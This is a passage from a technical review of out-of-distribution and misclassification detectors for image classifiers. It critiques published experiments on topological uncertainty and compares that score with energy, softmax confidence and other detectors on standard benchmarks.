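Suppose half the familiar images have a pTU of 1 and the other half a pTU of 3, while every unfamiliar image has a pTU of 2. With a few dozen images in each dataset, the p-value would be tiny. But each unfamiliar image has a higher pTU than exactly half of the familiar images, so a detector that flags images with high pTU has an AUROC of 50%.

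Large samples can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that the handwritten sixes in MNIST's training set are rotated slightly to the right compared with those in its test set. A test on the images gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the difference is hard to see and they found it harmless to the classifier. They state that their framework can't determine whether an individual sample is OOD.

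Using MAGDiff, which compares activation graphs edge by edge, Arnal and colleagues detected 7.4% of shifts with samples of 10 images and 80.4% with samples of 1,000, averaged over many datasets and types of shift. The individual images in the larger samples were no easier to classify as shifted.

A dataset test can also miss a few unfamiliar inputs among many familiar ones. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues with 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts when all the images were altered, but only 25% when a tenth were. They suggest that outlier detection, which examines inputs individually, may work better in such cases.

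A single-input detector is easy to turn into a dataset test. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) does this by scoring every input in two sets and comparing the scores with a t-test. Showing that a dataset test also works on single inputs requires evidence that individual scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, such as an AUROC, which Yeh and Yang don't report.

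Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, ran this kind of test on other Bayesian scores, with 5,000 training images and 500 sampled networks. Three of their five scores are based on the sampled networks' average logits. The other two use entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the sampled networks' average probabilities. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, which leaves the part due to their disagreement. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

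| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 79.25 | 94.22 | 93.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.80 | 91.08 | 78.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.72 | 83.37 | 78.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 95.85 | 96.94 | 56.43 |

Disagreement worked well for the digit network but was barely better than chance on textures. One reason may be that the CIFAR-10 networks started from pretrained weights and used a prior based on them, which could have left the samples too similar to disagree much. pTU measures disagreement between diagrams instead of predictions, so it might do better or worse. Good results on digits would not be enough to recommend it for photographs.

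### Comparing four image datasets

Yeh and Yang converted all the images to greyscale and resized them to 28 by 28 pixels. They trained one network on each of SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and compared the pTU values of each network's own dataset with those of all four datasets. The table gives the p-values.

| Compared dataset | SVHN network | MNIST network | Fashion-MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
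| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At the 0.05 level, the test separates all nine pairs of different datasets and none of the three matching pairs. But Yeh and Yang write that it failed at this level to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, even though their table gives that pair a p-value of 0.026. A stricter level of 0.01 doesn't explain the mistake, because the test would then fail on Fashion-MNIST too. The significance markers are also inconsistent, since a p-value of 0.012 has two asterisks, which are reserved for values below 0.01. The sentence or the table may come from an earlier run.

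They attribute the supposed failure to the SVHN network's low accuracy, 70.36%, and suggest that it didn't activate enough units. Brightness might also explain why this p-value is the highest of the nine. In greyscale, SVHN and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs with many mid-grey pixels, whereas digits and clothing appear on black backgrounds. A test on average brightness alone might separate most of these datasets, but Yeh and Yang didn't compare pTU with any other score.

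The p-value of 0.053 for Fashion-MNIST against itself is close to a false alarm. When two samples come from the same distribution, a p-value this low occurs about 5% of the time, and three such comparisons have about a 15% chance of producing at least one. This result could easily be luck, but one comparison per dataset is too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Arnal and colleagues measured it for MAGDiff by repeatedly drawing two samples of unaltered images, and it stayed below 5%.

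The seven entries of 0.001 are probably the smallest value possible with the number of shuffles used. If so, they show that the differences were significant but not which was largest.

### Added noise

To see how the test responds to gradual shifts, Yeh and Yang added normally distributed noise with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1/3 to every pixel of the Fashion-MNIST images, then clipped the results to between 0 and 1. They raised $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 and compared each set with the set at $\mu=0$, repeating every comparison 100 times. The test rejected more often as $\mu$ rose. The 100 repetitions give each rejection rate a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

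Both sets in each comparison contain noise with the same spread before clipping, so the main difference between them is brightness. After clipping, an originally black pixel averages about 0.13 at $\mu=0$ and 0.5 at $\mu=0.5$. The curve therefore shows that the test detects brighter images, but not how it responds to noise itself. Detecting brightness is unsurprising for a score that depends on the square of the pixel values.

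Yeh and Yang trained four more networks on Fashion-MNIST images with such noise, at means of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Mild noise in training made the test reject less often, which they interpret as greater robustness. Strong noise could make it reject more often. Accuracy was 87.33% without added noise, rose to 88.39% at a mean of 0.1, and fell to 85.31% at 0.3.

Fewer rejections don't necessarily mean the network is more robust. A network whose pTU never changed would have very few rejections, even if its predictions were useless on brighter images. For someone monitoring a network, a lower rejection rate could also mean missed shifts. Accuracy at each value of $\mu$ would measure robustness more directly, but the paper doesn't report it.

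### Does the architecture matter?

Yeh and Yang state in their abstract that pTU is insensitive to the model's architecture. To examine this, they trained seven networks on Fashion-MNIST, each with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 80 hidden units. The networks had from two to eight layers of connections, with the hidden units spread over a different number of layers in each. The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

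| Layers of connections | Hidden units | Connection weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 63,520 | 87.56% |
| 3 | 64–16 | 51,360 | 87.33% |
| 4 | 40–20–20 | 32,760 | 86.90% |
| 6 | 20–20–16–12–12 | 16,856 | 86.1% |

The deeper networks are also much narrower. The six-layer network has about a quarter as many weights as the two-layer one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of width or total size.

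The results also contradict the abstract. The distribution of pTU over the images widened as the networks got deeper, and within each network the variances were most spread out in the last layer. Yeh and Yang take this as a sign that deeper networks are more flexible and carry more information, but accuracy fell to 83.24% with eight layers, which suggests the opposite.

A simpler explanation is that random differences between the sampled networks accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer multiplies an activation by an independent random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the product of these factors has a variance of 0.21 after two layers and 1.14 after eight. Narrow layers probably add to the effect because their diagrams have fewer entries to average over. The last layer's diagram has 89 entries in the two-layer network and 21 in the six-layer one.

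Yeh and Yang may have meant that the test's conclusions don't depend on the architecture. That could be true even if the pTU values change, but Yeh and Yang compared the four datasets using only the 784–64–16–10 design. Their theorem doesn't support the claim either, because its constant depends on the architecture. Fukushima and Kamata's detection rates also varied considerably between designs. Repeating the dataset comparisons with all seven networks would test the claim, and adding layers of equal width would show whether depth itself matters.

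## How the score stands beside energy-based and other detectors

No published study appears to have tested both TU, or a close variant of it, and the energy score on the same network, with either OOD or misclassified inputs. So there are also no figures for how network size affects the comparison. Lacombe and colleagues compared TU only with softmax confidence, and Yeh and Yang tested their Bayesian version without a competing score. Datta and colleagues cite both the TU and energy papers, but their method doesn't score individual images.

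Fukushima and Kamata call TU complementary to softmax confidence, energy-based scores and ODIN, but they ran none of the three. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax before reading off the confidence. The closest thing to a test is Girrbach and colleagues' comparison on batches of corrupted images, in which TU detected fewer batches than the softmax probabilities did on two of three datasets. The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns how strong the competing scores are.

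### Softmax and energy on standard networks

OpenOOD is a benchmark that standardizes datasets and evaluation so that detectors from different papers can be compared. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and three of its unfamiliar datasets also appear in the 2021 experiments. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

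| Unfamiliar images | TU, 2021 network | Softmax confidence, 2021 network | Softmax confidence, OpenOOD networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 58.3 | 92.6 |
| SVHN | 65.8 | 27.6 | 91.5 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 32.6 | 89.9 |

On house numbers, TU beat softmax confidence by 38 points on the 2021 network, but softmax confidence scored 64 points higher on the OpenOOD networks than on the 2021 network. On textures, the two differences were 25 and 57 points, so in both cases the choice of network mattered more than the choice of score.

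The 26-point gap between softmax confidence and TU on house numbers comes from tests on different networks, so it doesn't show that softmax confidence is the better score. Both scores depend on the network's weights and activations, and TU could also be much higher on a better network. The tests also differ in their images. Lacombe and colleagues took their familiar cases from the training set and cut small patches out of the texture photographs, whereas a test that shrinks the whole photograph would show the network very different images.

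The table, like Hein and colleagues' earlier result on house numbers, suggests that the 2021 baseline was weak because of the network, not the datasets. With a baseline of 91.5% on house numbers, even a perfect detector could gain only 8.5 points, compared with 72 on the 2021 network.

Detectors have more room to improve on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Softmax confidence reached 87.2% on CIFAR-100 and 88.9% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, with false-alarm rates of 53% and 43%. Lacombe and colleagues did not test their CIFAR-10 network on either dataset.

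The same comparison includes ASH-P, a variant of the energy score that sets the smallest activations to zero before computing the energy. Its AUROCs were 94.0% on MNIST, 91.3% on house numbers and 89.2% on textures, each within about 1.3 points of the AUROC for softmax confidence.

*GradPCA* (2025) compares the plain energy score with softmax confidence on one network and six unfamiliar datasets. Their average AUROCs were almost equal, at 90.9% for energy and 90.6% for softmax confidence. Energy did slightly better on house numbers (95.2% to 94.0%) and slightly worse on textures (84.0% to 86.0%). The average FPR at 95% TPR differed much more, at 31% for energy and 47% for softmax confidence. Even on textures, where its AUROC was lower, energy had the lower FPR (48% to 59%). Comparing TU with energy on AUROC alone could miss a difference of this size.

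The gap in AUROC is wider on ImageNet. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested both scores on ResNet-50 with four unfamiliar datasets, and energy averaged 86.2% while softmax confidence averaged 81.4%. The number of classes probably contributes to the gap. The largest logit, which dominates the energy, often performs about as well as softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 but can do substantially better when there are many more classes. Energy is therefore a harder baseline to beat on large problems, where TU is untested.

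### A comparison of 22 detectors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) provide the broadest recent evidence in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 22 scores on two main architectures, a convolutional network trained from scratch (VGG-13) and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They used 280 trained copies of VGG-13, covering three training methods, and 40 of the ViT.

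None of the 22 scores is topological. Eleven use the logits, the probabilities or a learned confidence output, and the other eleven use the activations of the next-to-last layer, called the features. None uses activations from earlier layers, so the study can't show whether examining the whole network helps.

The unfamiliar datasets fall into three groups by distance from the training data, measured with CLIP, a separate model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near group includes CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the middle group includes house numbers, and the far group includes textures.

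The comparison used two measures, AURC and AUGRC. Both rank predictions from most to least trusted and track the errors as a user accepts more of them. If, for example, one of four predictions is wrong and the score trusts it least, the error rates among the accepted predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 25%. If the score trusts it most, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%. AURC averages these error rates. AUGRC instead counts accepted mistakes as a share of all four inputs, so the second score gets 25% at every step, and a single highly trusted mistake counts for less than it does in AURC.

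For each setting, they then identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these top groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Right vs wrong predictions | GEN, softmax confidence, learned confidence | GEN, softmax confidence |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | No clear leader |
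| Middle OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

GEN computes a form of entropy from the softmax probabilities. CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the weights of each class. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, relative to their distance from the training average. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training inputs. Most of the leading scores for the ViT measure how much of an input's features lies outside the patterns found in the training data.

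Probability-based scores were best at finding wrong predictions on both architectures, while geometry-based scores became stronger on VGG-13 as the shift grew. The exception was VGG-13 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where energy stayed in the top group at every distance. TU's published image results are mostly for CIFAR-10, so the missing energy baseline is especially important there.

The top groups don't show how large the leads were, so a score outside a group may not be much worse. With 22 scores there are 231 pairs to compare, and at the 5% level about 12 would appear different by chance even if all the scores were equally good. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct for this in their main results. When they did, every top group kept its original members, so there is stronger evidence that those scores belong in the top groups than that the excluded scores are worse. The results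 also depended little on the measure. Under FPR at 95% TPR, the original winner stayed in the top group in 83% of the 48 OOD settings.

They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new network from the geometry of its features on the training data. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network. The best score on the shortlist was much closer to the best of all 22 than CTM, the strongest single choice. On far OOD data, the average shortfall in AUGRC was 0.50 for the shortlist and 2.57 for CTM. But a random shortlist of the same length reduced the shortfall to 1.43, because each list is judged by its best score, and the user still has to choose one score from the list. The predictor was also no better than a random shortlist on ViTs and ImageNet networks, so users could not rely on it to decide in advance when to choose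 a given detector.

### Why energy can miss wrong predictions

Many misclassified inputs lie near the border between two classes, where the network gives both classes a high logit. Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between logits, so it falls when the second class's logit is close to the first's. Energy sums the exponentials of all the logits, so a high logit for the second class makes the input look more familiar.

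For example, the logits (10, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.9999 and an energy of −10.00. If the second logit rises to 9.5, the confidence drops to 0.62, a clear warning, but the energy falls to −10.47, which counts as slightly safer.

The same effect can make an unfamiliar input score as familiar. If all ten classes have a logit of 8, the confidence is only 10%, but the energy is −10.30, lower than the −10.00 of an input with one logit of 10 and nine of 0. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe this problem for networks whose classes are clustered together, where an input in the middle of a cluster moderately activates several classes. They suggest that NNGuide does well on CIFAR-10 because it lowers the score of inputs that point in a different direction from their nearest training neighbours.

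They attribute the change of leader under strong shift to feature size. If a network's last layer has no biases, doubling the features doubles every logit. An unfamiliar image with unusually large features can therefore get a very low energy even if the direction of those features doesn't match any class well. CTM uses only the angle, so doubling the features doesn't change its score. This explanation is plausible, but they call it exploratory and did not test it by training networks with controlled feature sizes.

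### What this means for TU

Like the energy score, TU depends on the size of the activations, but in TU unusually large activations raise the distance from the reference diagram and so count as a warning. This should help detect the unfamiliar images that the energy score accepts because their features are too large. It can also make TU flag a familiar input on which the network is clearly right.

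Suppose a final layer has two input units, with connection weights of (2, 1) to the first class and (1, 2) to the second. If a typical input of the first class has activations of (3, 1), the reference diagram is {6, 3, 2}.

| Activations | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy | Diagram | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (7, 5) | 0.88 | −7.13 | {6, 3, 2} | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (6, 6) | 0.50 | −6.69 | {4, 4, 2} | 1.29 |
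| (6, 2) | (14, 10) | 0.98 | −14.02 | {12, 6, 4} | 4.04 |

The second input produces an exact tie between classes, so its prediction is the least reliable. Softmax confidence and energy both rank it as the most suspicious of the three inputs, but TU gives its highest score to the third, which has the clearest prediction. If the third input were an unfamiliar image, however, only TU would correctly flag it.

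Dividing each diagram by its length would remove the effect of size. The first and third diagrams would become identical, and only the tie would differ from the reference, by a distance of about 0.18. But the score would then miss an unfamiliar image that produced larger activations in the same proportions.

Results for Mahalanobis distance, which compares features with class averages, suggest that this trade is often worthwhile. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, Mahalanobis++, a variant that first scales all features to the same length, beat the original in 93% of cases on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT. It still rarely reached a top group in that comparison, although on ImageNet it ranked first more often than any other score. Scaling may therefore improve TU without making it competitive on small images.

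CTM and fDBD retain information about which units are active and how those units relate to the classes. TU discards this information by sorting, so the success of CTM and fDBD under strong shift doesn't imply that TU will succeed there too, even though all three use activations. Mahalanobis distance also retains this information, but it still usually fell short of the top groups on the smaller datasets.

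For detecting wrong predictions, the evidence supports starting with softmax confidence. The 2021 form of TU measures whether the network's activity is typical of the predicted class, but does not compare that class with the second most likely one. Fukushima and Kamata's version, which learns from known failures, could detect signs of error that the original cannot use.

### Designing a fair test

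A fair test would compute every score on the same trained networks. To separate the effects of width and depth, one series of networks could have a fixed depth and hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, and another could have a fixed width and two, four or eight hidden layers. A third series, of convolutional networks, would show whether the results extend to the designs most image benchmarks use.

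Each design needs several training runs, because a single run could make the same method look excellent or poor. For example, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a false positive rate of 28% for ASH-P on MNIST, with a spread of 20 points.

The test should also report each network's accuracy, because larger networks are often more accurate and the effects of size and accuracy are easy to confuse. Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks differed only in their training, yet no detector was best for all of them, and the most accurate networks did not have the highest average OOD scores. Training some of the smaller networks to match the larger ones' accuracy would help to isolate the effect of size.

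The familiar images should be split into three separate sets, with the training images used for the reference diagrams, a second set for thresholds and settings, and a third for the final results. This separation matters more for well-trained networks because, late in training, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their average, a pattern known as neural collapse. The pattern is often weaker on test images than on training images, so using training images as the familiar cases would make TU look better than it is.

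Researchers should also choose the layers and any rescaling on the second set, without using unfamiliar images. Otherwise, detectors tuned to the test datasets would have an advantage.

The main comparison would be between TU and three other detectors: softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis++. TU should be tested both in its original form and with diagrams scaled to equal length. The controls should include the length of the activation vector and the sorted list of rescaled activations. The length control should flag vectors that are either shorter or longer than those of familiar images, because unfamiliar images often produce shorter vectors but can produce longer ones under strong shift.

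A comparison should report OOD detection and misclassification detection separately. The OOD test should compare unfamiliar images only with correctly classified familiar ones, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did, so that flagging misclassified familiar images doesn't improve a score's result. The misclassification test should use only familiar test images and compare right predictions with wrong ones. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes only 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so the misclassification results will be less precise than the size of the test set suggests. Results on near and far OOD datasets should also be reported separately, because an average over both can hide that different detectors do best on each.

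The claim that TU complements energy needs one more comparison. Even if TU were worse on its own, it could improve a combined score by catching inputs that energy misses. ViM offers a model for this. It adds the energy to a distance that it has multiplied by a constant, which makes the distance's training average equal to the average largest logit. The equivalent for TU would be

$$S(x)=E(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{TU}(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{average largest logit}}{\text{average TU}}$$

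with both averages taken over familiar inputs. If these averages are 12 and 0.6, $\alpha$ is 20. A typical input with an energy of −12 and a TU of 0.6 scores 0, and one with an energy of −12 and a TU of 0.9 scores 6. Energy alone can't tell them apart. TU is complementary only if the combined score beats energy on new data, and the spanning tree is useful only if the same formula does worse with the sorted list in place of TU.

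The results should also include running time. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not evaluate it systematically, but they report that most of their scores took less than a minute per network and dataset once the features were available. The energy score needs only one exponential per class. According to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023), the only extra computation in ASH is a partial sort of one layer's activations. The sorted-list control would take a similar amount of computation.

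At the speed Lacombe and colleagues measured, computing TU on a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs would take about 2.6 hours for 10,000 images. A final layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs has about a 78th as many connections, so it would take about two minutes. Fukushima and Kamata say TU needs little computation, which is reasonable for their networks, whose largest layer has 25,600 connections. For large networks, the test should time the final-layer and whole-network versions separately, since only the final-layer version is likely to be practical with the 2021 software.
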